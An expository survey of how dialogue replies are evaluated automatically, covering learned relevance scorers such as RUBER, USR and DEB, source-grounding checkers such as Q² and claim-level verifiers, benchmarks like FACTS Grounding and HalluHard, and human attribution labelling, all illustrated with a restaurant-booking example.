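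Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to do the same job. The model takes in more of the conversation, along with a fact that the reply is supposed to use, and estimates the probability that the reply is the real next turn. To check fluency, another component hides each word of the reply in turn and measures how predictable it is. USR then combines the components into one score, using weights derived from human ratings even though the U stands for "unsupervised".

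On Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about supplied facts, USR had a correlation of 0.42 with overall human ratings, compared with 0.34 for the best word-overlap metric. On Persona Chat, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.25.

Mehri and Eskenazi expect a generic reply to get a probability of about 0.5, because it turns up among the random replies as often as among the real ones. With equal numbers of real and random replies in training, the best possible classifier would assign

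P(real) = P(reply | history) / (P(reply | history) + P(reply))

This depends only on the likelihood ratio, so a perfect classifier of this kind would rank replies exactly as pointwise mutual information does. With the invented figures used for that score, reply C gets 0.73, while A, B and D all get more than 0.9999. The classifier gives the generic reply a lower score, but it scores the correct answer and the one with the wrong time almost the same.

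### Sharing a topic is enough

Those figures assume that the classifier hasn't seen the booking record. Including the record would help a perfect classifier, since it makes "9" unlikely, but a real one has little chance to learn this from randomly drawn replies. Most of those replies are about something unrelated, so the network can reject them by topic alone. Almost none would have the right restaurant and day but the wrong time, so the network can do well in training without comparing the digits.

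Reply B therefore passes. Reply D also passes, because asking how many people are coming suits almost any booking. RUBER's network couldn't detect that the user had already given the number anyway, because its input is only the user's latest message and "There are two of us" came earlier.

Testing for this weakness requires bad replies that stay close to the topic. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced DailyDialog++, a dataset with such replies. Annotators wrote five irrelevant replies to each of 11,429 conversation histories, using words from the history or closely related ones. In one conversation, somebody boasts that 30 push-ups a minute is a piece of cake, and an irrelevant reply offers the listener a piece of cake before the gym.

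The researchers trained several scorers using random replies as the bad examples, then tested them on equal numbers of good and bad replies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. BERT+DNN is a small network that uses BERT's word vectors, and DEB is a version of BERT trained further on 727 million Reddit exchanges.

| Scorer | Accuracy when bad replies are random | Accuracy when bad replies reuse the history's words |
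|---|---|---|
| RUBER | 78% | 65% |
| BERT+DNN | 75% | 60% |
| DEB | 88% | 67% |

Even these figures overstate DEB's performance, because most of its correct answers were on the good replies. It rejected only 45.6% of the irrelevant ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Adding the written irrelevant replies for just 100 conversations to the training data raised DEB's rejection rate to 70.9%, and training on the full set of random and written irrelevant replies gave it an overall accuracy of 93% on the harder test. But the scorers may have partly learned how the annotators write. When BERT+DNN was trained with only the written irrelevant replies as negative examples, it scored 88% on the harder test and 60% on the easy one, although a model that had learned to recognize relevance should find the easy test's random replies easier to judge. Length may have been one clue, since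 the irrelevant replies averaged 13.8 words and the relevant ones 10.1. DEB was less affected and still scored 86% on the easy test.

A scorer's accuracy at spotting random replies is also a poor predictor of how well it agrees with people. On replies from five dialogue systems, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.13 for RUBER, 0.01 for BERT+DNN and 0.52 for DEB.

None of this training would help with reply B, because the reply is relevant. A scorer would need bad examples that are wrong in only one fact, such as copies of the reference reply with the time changed.

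### Moving to other conversations

The correlations below come from the comparison by Yeh and colleagues. The last two columns cover DailyDialog conversations with replies from stronger systems, and chats with the bots Meena and Mitsuku. These chats have no reference replies, so ADEM and RUBER can't score them.

| Scorer | Topical-Chat | Persona Chat | DailyDialog | Meena and Mitsuku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
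| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.06 | |
| RUBER | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.08 | |
| USR | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| DEB | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

ADEM, which had reached a correlation of 0.43 on its own test data, no longer showed any. RUBER did worst on DailyDialog, even though Yeh and colleagues had trained their copy on DailyDialog conversations. RUBER's weak results were partly due to its old word vectors, and a version using BERT reached correlations of 0.34, 0.27 and 0.13 on the first three datasets. DEB, also trained on DailyDialog conversations, did best on that dataset but poorly on Topical-Chat.

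USR's correlation was also higher for replies that systems had picked from existing text (0.40) than for replies they had generated (0.13). The lower figure is more relevant today because most current chatbots generate their replies.

Averaging all the metrics gave correlations of 0.46 on Topical-Chat and 0.52 on Persona Chat, better than any single metric, but only 0.16 on DailyDialog. Combining scorers evidently cancels some of their errors, but not the ones they share, and most of these scorers may share errors because they learned from randomly drawn replies.

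### Length and fluency do nearly as well

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, asked whether such metrics do better than two measures that ignore the conversation: the reply's length and its perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model. They tested three dialogue metrics. DialogRPT predicts how Reddit users would react to a reply, MAUDE is trained to tell real replies from artificial bad ones, and USL-H combines checks on grammar, relevance and likelihood.

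On Topical-Chat, a simple combination of length and perplexity correlated better with human ratings than any of the three metrics did. On Persona Chat, the combination came close to USL-H, the best of the three. On DailyDialog, perplexity alone did about as well as USL-H.

USL-H's own scores also correlated with length on two datasets. On Persona Chat they correlated at 0.50 with human ratings and 0.51 with the number of words, and on Topical-Chat at 0.32 and 0.36. A good metric would also correlate with length if the longer replies in a dataset were better, so this doesn't prove that USL-H measures length. On DailyDialog its correlation with length was −0.21, so it doesn't tend to give longer replies higher scores on every dataset. But if two measures that don't use the conversation can match a metric's correlation with human ratings, that correlation is weak evidence that the metric measures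 relevance. In the restaurant example, a metric that relied on length would score D, with 14 words, above A, with 9.

Durmus and colleagues found the same pattern in checks against a source text, where the amount of copying predicted human labels better than the trained checkers did. For summaries, they reduced the problem by training a checker whose internal representation of a summary contained as little information as possible about how much the summary copied. Among summarizers that were faithful but copied little, existing checkers picked the better of two systems 38% of the time, and the new checker 59%.

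In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) raise a more general objection, based on translation and summarization. They show that using a reference-free metric amounts to judging one text generator with another. Systems that resemble the metric get higher scores, and better text may get lower ones, even when people wrote it. A developer can also generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score, as in the search for the tweets that ADEM scores highest. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using such metrics to diagnose a system's behaviour and advise against using them to measure progress. Mehri and Eskenazi likewise recommend USR for choosing between versions during development, but not for claiming that one method beats another.

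### Checking a reply against earlier turns

Contradictions are usually on topic, so a relevance scorer is badly suited to finding them. If the system tells the user that the Green Fork is all vegetarian and later recommends its steak, both replies are about the restaurant's food.

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) framed contradiction detection as a task for an entailment model. The method assumes that any contradiction is between two sentences. The detector pairs the new reply with each of the system's earlier turns, and with each line of its persona if it has one, and labels each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The steak reply would contradict "The Green Fork is all vegetarian", and a developer could use the highest contradiction probability from any pair as the reply's score.

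Checking a reply against each earlier turn creates many chances for a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless pairs and its errors are independent, a harmless reply after 20 earlier turns has a 33% chance of being flagged at least once. Some apparent contradictions are legitimate updates. For example, a restaurant may be full when the user first asks and have a table ten minutes later.

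The training examples determine what the labels mean. *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (2019) used real next turns from Persona Chat as its examples of entailment. Its contradictions were mostly jumbles of words from the conversation, with some real contradictions from a general collection of sentence pairs. But a good reply seldom follows logically from the previous turn. "There is a table at 7" is a good reply to "Can they take us on Friday?", but the question doesn't imply it. A model trained on these labels probably learns to label a reply "entailment" when it is fluent and on topic, which is much the same thing that RUBER learns.

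Later datasets have more realistic contradictions. DECODE includes contradictions from chats between two people and between people and bots. The outputs of detectors trained on it correlate well with human judgments, according to *A Stack-Propagation Framework for Low-Resource Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2024). Another dataset, KvPI, is used to compare replies with a structured profile of the speaker.

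A contradiction detector would still pass all four restaurant replies. B conflicts with the booking record, but with nothing in the conversation. C makes no claim that could conflict with anything. D ignores something the user said, but Dialogue NLI covers only contradictions with the system's own turns. Adding the user's turns wouldn't be enough, because "How many are you?" doesn't contradict "There are two of us", and an entailment model has no label for an unnecessary question.

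Pairing also misses contradictions that depend on two earlier turns. Suppose the system says that the restaurant closes on public holidays, then that Friday is a public holiday, and then offers a table for Friday. The offer is compatible with either statement alone, but not with both. Checking the offer against every combination of two earlier turns would find this, but after 20 turns that takes 190 comparisons instead of 20. A model that reads the whole history at once avoids the extra comparisons, though it has to find the relevant turns itself.

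### Small scorers today

Developers now more often prompt a large language model to grade replies. Preference models still learn from human judgments, specifically people's choices between two replies. Contradiction datasets are also used to make chatbots keep to their personas, and *MoCoRP* (2025), a study of such chatbots, notes that work with these datasets has focused on this use.

The older scorers need much less computing power. In *Proxy Indicators for the Quality of Open-domain Dialogues*, Nedelchev, Lehmann and Usbeck (2021) scored replies with BERT models trained on general language tasks, such as detecting whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each model has 110 million parameters, and scoring takes about half an hour on a laptop. A weighted combination of their scores had a correlation with overall human ratings of 0.50 on Topical-Chat and 0.53 on Persona Chat, higher than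 USR on both. USR better matched human ratings of whether a reply fitted the conversation, with 0.53 against 0.40 on Persona Chat, probably because it had been trained on dialogue.

A scorer this small could suit projects like the Hebrew and Arabic counselling service, whose developers couldn't send conversations to an outside company. It could also remove off-topic replies before a more expensive judge scores the rest. But correlations of 0.11 and 0.23 on replies from Meena and Mitsuku give little reason to trust USR or DEB with current chatbots, which rarely go off topic. Small scorers are more likely to work where developers can label examples from the conversations they need to judge. In document search, *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* reports such a success in its title.

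## Checking a reply against its source text

To catch reply B, a metric has to compare it with the booking record, which gives the time as 7 pm. The simplest metric of this kind counts the words the reply shares with the source text, while the most elaborate ones split the reply into claims and look for evidence for each. All of them measure only whether a reply is attributable to its source.

### Counting shared words

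Knowledge F1 compares the words in a reply with those in its source text, whereas other overlap metrics compare the reply with a reference reply. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. The booking record, "green fork friday one table for two 7 pm", has nine words.

| | Candidate reply | Words shared with the record | Knowledge F1 |
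|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct paraphrase | none | 0 |
| B | wrong time | green, fork, table, friday | 0.42 |
| C | generic reply | none | 0 |
| D | right time, needless question | green, fork, table, 7, friday | 0.43 |

D shares one more word with the record than B does, but its four extra words cancel nearly all of that advantage. Without the question, D would score 0.53.

Knowledge F1 also ignores word order. *Q²* (Honovich et al., 2021) gives the example of a chatbot whose source text said that Italian cuisine had heavily influenced French cuisine. The chatbot replied that French cuisine had influenced Italian cuisine. This reverses the source's claim, but the reply's Knowledge F1 is 0.86.

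On average, Knowledge F1, which measures a reply's overlap with its source, is higher for accurate replies. Honovich and colleagues labelled replies from two chatbots that were supposed to base each reply on a sentence from Wikipedia. For one chatbot, average overlap was 0.43 for replies consistent with the source and 0.30 for inconsistent ones. For the other, it was 0.53 and 0.27. They also built artificial systems by mixing consistent and inconsistent replies in different proportions, and overlap ranked these well, with an average correlation of 0.88. Real systems are harder to rank because they also differ in how much they copy, and copying raises Knowledge F1.

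### Testing the whole reply for entailment

An entailment model can take word order into account. Honovich and colleagues used one to compare each reply with its source text, and scored entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0.

The model has to give one label to the whole reply, which is awkward for all four restaurant replies. The booking record doesn't show who "they" are in A or which evening "that evening" is, so the model could reasonably label a correct answer "neutral". B contradicts the record if the record lists every free table, and is neutral otherwise. C is neutral because it makes no claim. D combines a statement that follows from the record with a question, which can't follow from anything, so the model could label it either way.

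The "neutral" label therefore covers replies with quite different problems, and some replies with no problem. BEGIN, a dialogue dataset from the same year, has separate labels for hallucinated, off-topic and generic replies, all of which an entailment model would classify as neutral.

### Q²: asking the same question of both texts

Q² checks a reply one detail at a time. It marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, and for each one, a language model writes questions that the phrase answers. A second model answers the questions from the reply alone, and Q² discards any question if the answer isn't the marked phrase. It also discards questions with "I" or "you" as the subject, or with "my" or "your" anywhere, because these are usually about opinions.

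The second model answers the remaining questions from the source text or marks them as unanswerable. If the two answers to a question are identical, the question scores 1. Otherwise, an entailment model compares them, which allows "LA" to match "Los Angeles". The question is added to each answer for context. Entailment scores 1, and a contradiction or a missing answer scores 0. If the result is neutral, Q² uses the word overlap between the answers as the score. The reply's score is the average over its questions.

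Reply B might produce these three questions:

| Question | Answer from the reply | Answer from the record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which restaurant has a table? | The Green Fork | Green Fork | 1 |
| Which day is the table? | Friday | Friday | 1 |
| When is the table? | 9 | 7 pm | 0 |

A developer can see from the third question exactly where the mistake is. But the average is 0.67, so B would pass the threshold of 0.5 that Honovich and colleagues chose only for illustration. A stricter threshold would reject B, but the same mistake in a longer reply would lower the average less. Taking the lowest score instead of the average would avoid this, but would also reject a good reply whenever a single question goes wrong.

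Q² sometimes generates bad questions. One chatbot wrote that purple was its favourite colour and that it lies between red and blue. The source supported the second claim, but Q² generated the question "What is purple?" and took "my favorite color" as the reply's answer, which didn't match the source. The opinion filter didn't remove the question because it contains no "my". Pronouns also cause problems. Reply A would produce questions about "they", which the booking record can't answer.

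If no usable question remains, Q² instead checks whether the source text entails the whole reply. That would probably happen with C, which would then score 0.5 and fail. D would pass with a score of 1, because its first sentence agrees with the record and its question contains nothing to check.

For the original test, three of the researchers labelled 1,088 chatbot replies. They calculated accuracy on 600 of them, half consistent with the source and half not.

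| Method | Accuracy | Inconsistent replies caught | Consistent replies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-reply entailment | 65.3% | 83.7% | 46.8% |
| Q², comparing answers by shared words | 73.1% | 91.0% | 55.2% |
| Q², comparing answers by entailment | 77.3% | 86.7% | 67.9% |

Whole-reply entailment rejected more than half of the good replies. Q² did better mainly because it accepted more of them.

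These results are now out of date, and they probably overstated Q²'s performance even then, because the researchers had left out consistent replies that were pure small talk. Q² found no usable question for 6% to 8% of the replies they selected, but for about 20% of replies picked at random. It would therefore fall back on the weaker method more often in an ordinary conversation.

### Splitting a reply into claims

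Most current checkers work with claims instead of questions. A language model splits the reply into claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. For each claim, the checker then finds the relevant passage in the source and uses a model to test whether the passage supports the claim.

| | Claim after rewriting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Green Fork can seat two people at 7 pm on Friday. | supported |
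| B | The Green Fork has a table at 9 pm on Friday. | not supported |
| C | none | nothing to check |
| D | The Green Fork has a table at 7 pm on Friday. | supported |

This is the first method in this section to give the right verdicts on both A and B. The verdict on A depends on the rewriting, in which the model has to take the restaurant's name from the system's earlier turn, the number of guests from the user's first message and the day from the user's last one.

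A mistake in the rewriting can make the verdict wrong even if every later step works. If the model rewrites "that evening" as "tonight", the checker looks for a table tonight, finds none in the record and rejects a correct reply. A mistake can also let a false reply pass. Suppose the conversation has moved on to a second restaurant, and the system wrongly says of it, "They have a table at 7 on Friday". If the model rewrites "they" as "the Green Fork", the record supports the rewritten claim and the checker accepts the reply.

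Even in datasets made for testing fact-checkers, many claims are unclear without their context. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, combined examples from 14 such datasets and ran a language model on each statement without its document. They discarded about 42% of the examples because the model classified the statement as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which can't be checked without knowing what "this" refers to. The 42% is a language model's estimate, and some of those statements may have been clear enough alongside their documents.

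Splitting a long text into parts does help when it contains one wrong detail. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker that goes through a text part by part. They used news summaries of several sentences, 57 of which the articles did not support. Their checker caught 33 of the 57, while a single model reading each summary whole caught 21. Across both supported and unsupported summaries, the checker was right on 15 that the single model got wrong, and eight of those depended on reading one sentence at a time. On claims from Wikipedia, however, the same strictness led it to reject fair paraphrases, and it accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the single model.

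### Small verifiers and large models

Developers would like to use a small, cheap model for the final decision because it has to be made for every claim. MiniCheck 7B is one such model, fine-tuned on about 35,000 examples, more than half of them synthetic.

Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck with larger general-purpose models on 1,749 claims. They used macro F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall computed for each of the two labels and then averaged. MiniCheck came second of nine with 73.4, just ahead of OpenAI's o1. The researchers then had four language models check the claims to find mistakes in the human labels. Where any model disagreed with a label, they used three more prompts to review the models' reasoning. People examined the 344 cases that remained and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous claims, together about 16% of all the claims.

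With the labels corrected and the ambiguous claims removed, MiniCheck scored 81.2 and dropped to fifth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 86.0, followed by o1 with 85.4. The new ranking is probably more accurate, but the method may slightly favour large models, since people re-examined a label only if a large model had disputed it.

Small verifiers have improved since then. The usual test is LLM-AggreFact, which measures whether a model can tell if an evidence document supports a statement (*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). Its score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the percentage of supported claims accepted and the percentage of unsupported claims rejected. Hobbs and Hinson report that by mid-November 2026, the five best published models scored between 78.5 and 79.5. All five are "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. A version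 with only 9 billion parameters scored 77.8. Hobbs and Hinson's own checker, a combination of three models that their company sells, scored 79.5.

Models with similar scores can make different errors. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) gave 495 of these claims to Jev, a commercial decision model, and to GPT-6 Astra, a frontier language model from OpenAI.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
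|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 46 of 198 | 28 of 198 |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

The difference in balanced accuracy is far too small to be meaningful with this many claims. But the second row matters more to a developer who wants to stop replies like B, and there Jev let through 18 more false claims than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra might have done better still with a different prompt, because this one made it answer with a single label, which it usually did without reasoning first. A higher reasoning setting raised its score only to 74.1%, but the instructions were the same.

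A rule that rejects claims whose numbers differ from those in the source might catch B, but it can also reject supported claims, for example when a reply rounds 1000.3 to 1000. Hobbs and Hinson's checker has such a rule. In a test on 29,320 claims, the rule rejected 29 unsupported claims and 107 supported ones. That is about 0.5% of each group, so the rule was about as likely to reject a supported claim as an unsupported one.

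Errors on single claims also add up over a whole reply. The checker accepted 82% of supported claims on average. If its mistakes were independent, a reply with five supported claims would have a 37% chance of passing all five checks.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 requests written by people, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Judge models grade each reply as a whole and fail it for a single unsupported claim.

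The best model in the first version scored 83.6%. A revised version in December 2025 kept the same requests but used newer judges and a slightly different prompt. The top scores in *The FACTS Leaderboard* were 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Because the judges changed, the drop from 83.6% doesn't mean that models got worse.

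Those judges often make mistakes. The developers compared them with human labels on 320 replies, 252 of which were grounded. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded replies and wrongly rejected 42 grounded ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. Gemini agreed with the human labels on 76% of the replies and GPT-5 on 72%. Marking every reply as grounded would have given 79% agreement but caught none of the ungrounded replies.

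Judges may also favour their own company's models. In the first version, models rated their own replies about 3% higher than those of other models. The two judges in the revised version come from Google and OpenAI, whose models take the first four places. This possible bias can't explain the whole ranking, since OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2%, but it makes gaps of a few points weak evidence that one model is better than another.

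The separate check for vague replies like C is lenient. In the first version, a reply was disqualified only if all three judges agreed that it didn't address the request. On a labelled test set, the individual judges appear to have missed between 63% and 81% of the replies that didn't address the request.

### HalluHard: following the citations

In FACTS Grounding, the document comes with the request, but in open conversation a system often has to find its own sources, and the checker has to find them again. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this second setting in *HalluHard*, using 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. They told each model to cite a source for every factual claim. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three replies.

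In domains other than programming, the checker takes up to five claims from each reply. For each claim, it searches the web, opens the cited source, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist, doesn't match the citation, or doesn't support what the reply says. For example, one reply correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of test questions, but described the questions as time-sensitive, although the paper says their answers should not change over time.

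The researchers used a different method for programming replies and had a model judge each one as a whole. A reply may define a function and then use it, and a checker that searches the web for that function alone will wrongly report that it doesn't exist.

| | Failure rate without web search | Failure rate with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

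Without web search, the models had to cite sources from memory, which is much harder than answering from a supplied document. With web search, they mostly cited real sources but still misreported their content. On research questions, 7.0% of Claude's claims had a bad reference, while 29.5% had content the source didn't support. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. A checker that only confirmed the cited papers exist would have missed most of these failures.

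Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. Failure rates rose over the three turns in the domains with citations but fell in programming, where the follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

The checker agreed with human labels on 87.9% of its decisions about content, not far below the 92.5% agreement between the two human labellers. An earlier checker that uses only search-result snippets reached 81.8%. The comparison covered just over 120 claims from ten replies, all about research papers, so it provides little evidence about performance in law or medicine.

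Newer models still hallucinate, even when given the source text. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard on summarizing supplied texts, run by the company Vectara. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a hallucination rate of 5.6%. The latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all had higher rates, between 6.5% and 19.2%.

### Why reply D passes

Reply D passes nearly all of these checks. The record supports its one claim, and the question after it makes no claim to check. In FACTS Grounding, the prompt that Jacovi and colleagues chose for two of their three judges explicitly exempts opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers from needing support. This is sensible for a source check, since no document could support "How many are you?", but it lets a system ask for the same information repeatedly without losing points.

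A system can also ignore the user while sticking closely to its source. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) gives an example in which a basketball fan names Stephen Curry as their favourite player and asks whether the other person knew he has a brother. One possible reply recites the brother's playoff record and his move to another team straight from the source text, without reacting to anything the fan said.

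Making a system rely more on its source text can make its replies less coherent. Yang and colleagues tested a method that increases the source text's influence on each word a model writes. On one set of conversations, the method scored higher than always choosing the most likely word on all three of their measures of faithfulness to the source, but the coherence score fell from 57.3 to 52.8. A developer who measured only faithfulness would have missed that drop.

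Using the conversation itself as the source text helps a little. Honovich and colleagues used Q² to compare a reply with an earlier turn or a line of the speaker's persona. Q² judged consistency correctly in 74% of cases, compared with 67% for entailment alone. But D's question still contains no claim to compare. A checker would first have to turn the question into the claim it presupposes, "The user has not said how many people are coming", and then compare that claim with the user's first message.

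## Human attribution labels and what they showed about the metrics

Every accuracy figure for a source checker depends on labels from people, who read a reply and its source text and decide whether the source supports the reply. This can be hard to decide when a reply depends on the conversation for its meaning or mixes a supported fact with an opinion. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure for such cases, and later studies of dialogue adapted it.

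### The "according to" test

The procedure, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), has two stages. The rater first reads the conversation and the reply without the source text and decides whether all the information in the reply is interpretable. If it is, the rater sees the source text and decides whether it supports all of that information, so a reply with even one unsupported detail fails.

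With s for the reply, c for the conversation and the time of the reply, and P for the source text, the reply is attributable if an ordinary reader would agree that

"According to P, E(c, s)"

Here E(c, s) is the reply's explicature, a paraphrase that makes sense without the conversation. For reply A in the restaurant example, the rater would ask whether it is accurate to say, "According to the booking record, the Green Fork can seat two people at seven on Friday." It is, so A passes. B fails the same test because of the time.

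Hiding the source text in the first stage makes raters stricter, because raters who can see the source can use it to fill in whatever an unclear reply leaves out.

The definition covers only statements, so it applies to D's first sentence but not to its question. Raters also have to ignore relevance. In one example, a user asks when the "British invasion" in pop music happened, and the system lists the bands that led it. The source supports the list, so the raters correctly marked the reply as attributable, although it doesn't answer the question.

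To check the procedure, Rashkin and colleagues had raters label replies from models trained to answer questions with or without the source text. Raters judged about 87% of the interpretable replies attributable when the model had the source and 22% to 25% when it didn't. With practice, they needed a little over a minute for each dialogue reply.

### BEGIN's three labels

In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) used a simpler scheme to build BEGIN, a collection of labelled replies for testing metrics. They trained four systems (GPT-2, T5, DoHA and CTRL-Dialog) on each of three corpora in which people chat with a text to draw on: Wizard of Wikipedia and Topical-Chat, which cover many subjects, and CMU-DoG, which is about films. They collected 12,288 replies from the systems, and three people labelled each one.

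| Label | Meaning | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable | The source supports all the information | 23.5% |
| Not attributable | The source doesn't support some of the information, even if it is true | 70.1% |
| Generic | Too vague to tell the user anything new | 6.4% |

In a pilot, the researchers tried to separate contradictions, off-topic replies and other unsupported claims, but the boundaries were too hard to define. Agreement on the three broader labels was 0.7 (Krippendorff's alpha). The researchers left out replies that got three different labels, so the test lacks some of the hardest cases. CTRL-Dialog, which they trained to stay close to its source, had the lowest share of unattributable replies, at 30.8%.

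In the restaurant example, A and D would probably count as fully attributable, B as not attributable and C as generic. The raters saw only the source text, the previous turn and the reply, so they couldn't have known that D's question was unnecessary.

### Invented facts beat vague replies

Dziri and colleagues then scored the BEGIN replies with metrics that compare a reply with its source text. These included BLEU, ROUGE-L, word-overlap F1, BERTScore, two other similarity metrics, and Q², which compares answers to questions about the reply. Fully attributable replies had the highest median score on every metric.

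However, the overlap and similarity metrics gave generic replies a lower median score than unattributable ones. This is the wrong order for most users, who are better off with "I'm not sure about that" than with an invented fact. An invented fact usually shares some words with the source, while a vague reply may share none, which is also why B scored higher than C on Knowledge F1. Q² scored generic and unattributable replies about the same.

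Copying had an even stronger effect. The researchers grouped replies by the average length of the passages copied from the source. On every metric, unsupported replies that copied a lot scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased. Among replies that copied little, only Q² of these metrics still clearly separated supported replies from unsupported ones. It probably did better because it compares answers, so a paraphrase can score well if it gives the same answer as the source.

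No entailment classifier scored above 46% on the test, measured by F1 averaged over the three labels. The best were trained on about 8,000 examples made for this purpose, some with swapped names, changed verbs or added negations. Classifiers trained on existing datasets scored between 26% and 38%, and random guessing would score about 28%.

Some of those low scores come from the way the study matched entailment labels to BEGIN's, treating "neutral" as equivalent to "generic". If a reply adds a fact that the source doesn't mention, an entailment model should label it neutral, but BEGIN's raters should label it not attributable. The study would then count the model's correct answer as an error. This mismatch doesn't explain why the classifiers trained on the study's own examples reached only 46%, since they used BEGIN's three labels.

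### Longer source texts

The source texts average 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in Topical-Chat. On the two corpora with longer sources, the metrics gave supported and unsupported replies nearly identical scores.

Word overlap did worse on longer sources partly because of how F1 is calculated. Suppose two replies are each 15 words long, and one takes all its words from the source while the other takes only ten. With a 27-word source, their F1 scores are 0.71 and 0.48. With a 271-word source, they are 0.10 and 0.07, because both replies leave out nearly all of the source. Q² and the classifiers also did worse on the longer sources, perhaps because they had more text to search for the relevant sentence. The corpora also differ in subject and style, so length may not be the only cause.

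More recent detectors also do worse on long sources. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, collected 3,224 answers to single questions, each with a source text of up to 94,000 characters, and measured how well several detectors found the unsupported answers. A fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.73 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.50 on sources over 5,000. The F1 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, fell from 0.71 to 0.62. Over all lengths, the judge caught 82% of the unsupported answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were supported.

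Testing on artificial errors can hide such weaknesses. The fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on a dataset whose errors came from telling a model to answer wrongly, but scored between 0.66 and 0.67 on errors that models had made without being told to.

### Most of the human replies are unsupported too

The people who wrote the conversations in these three corpora often said things that the text they were given didn't support. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked two linguists to label 200 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. The linguists judged 62% of them wholly or partly unsupported, and crowd workers judged 74% of a sample of 4,000 the same way. The linguists' figures for CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat were 67% and 64%.

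In each corpus, over half of the unsupported content consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which are ordinary in conversation. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, one speaker says they were born and raised in Kentucky. The other, who has an encyclopedia sentence about the state, answers that their own parents come from there. The reply is friendly, but an encyclopedia couldn't support a claim about the speaker's parents.

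These human replies are a poor standard for a system that is supposed to keep to its source. Suppose the restaurant reference were "My sister loved it! They have a table at 7 on Friday". BLEU would score a system that invented a sister of its own higher than one that gave only the time. Perplexity has the same problem because it improves when a model predicts the invented sister. The BEGIN researchers therefore compared replies with the source text rather than with the human replies.

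Among Wizard of Wikipedia replies that followed a question, Rashkin and colleagues found that only 16% of the interpretable human replies were attributable, compared with 92% for a model trained to stay close to the source. A metric that uses the human replies as references could penalize this model for being faithful. But in QReCC, a collection of questions and answers, 88% of the human replies were attributable. Developers can check whether their own corpus has this problem by labelling a sample of its references.

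Systems trained on such replies also produce them. In the study of human replies, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-2, after training on Wizard of Wikipedia, gave wholly or partly unsupported replies 81% of the time. A version trained to stick to the source gave such replies only 36% of the time, but another 42% of its replies were "uncooperative", meaning supported by the source but unsuited to the conversation. Most of the uncooperative replies copied large parts of the source. A metric that checks only the source would count all of them as successes, although they made up about two thirds of this system's supported replies.

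### How reliable the human labels are

Trained raters agree with each other fairly well on dialogue. In the AIS study, Krippendorff's alpha for attribution was 0.76 on QReCC and 0.79 on Wizard of Wikipedia. Their agreement with experts was lower, at 0.54 on 50 QReCC replies, though the experts were two of the researchers. The raters were more lenient than the experts, mostly about names. They accepted a reply about John Mayer's charity although the matching sentence in the source gave only his surname.

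Raters can more easily miss a well-written error when the source is long. Chen and colleagues gave 18 raters two rounds of training, after which a single rater was right about 77% of the time. When two raters agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, that figure would be at least 92%, so raters may have tended to miss the same errors. The researchers collected up to six labels per sentence to reduce the problem.

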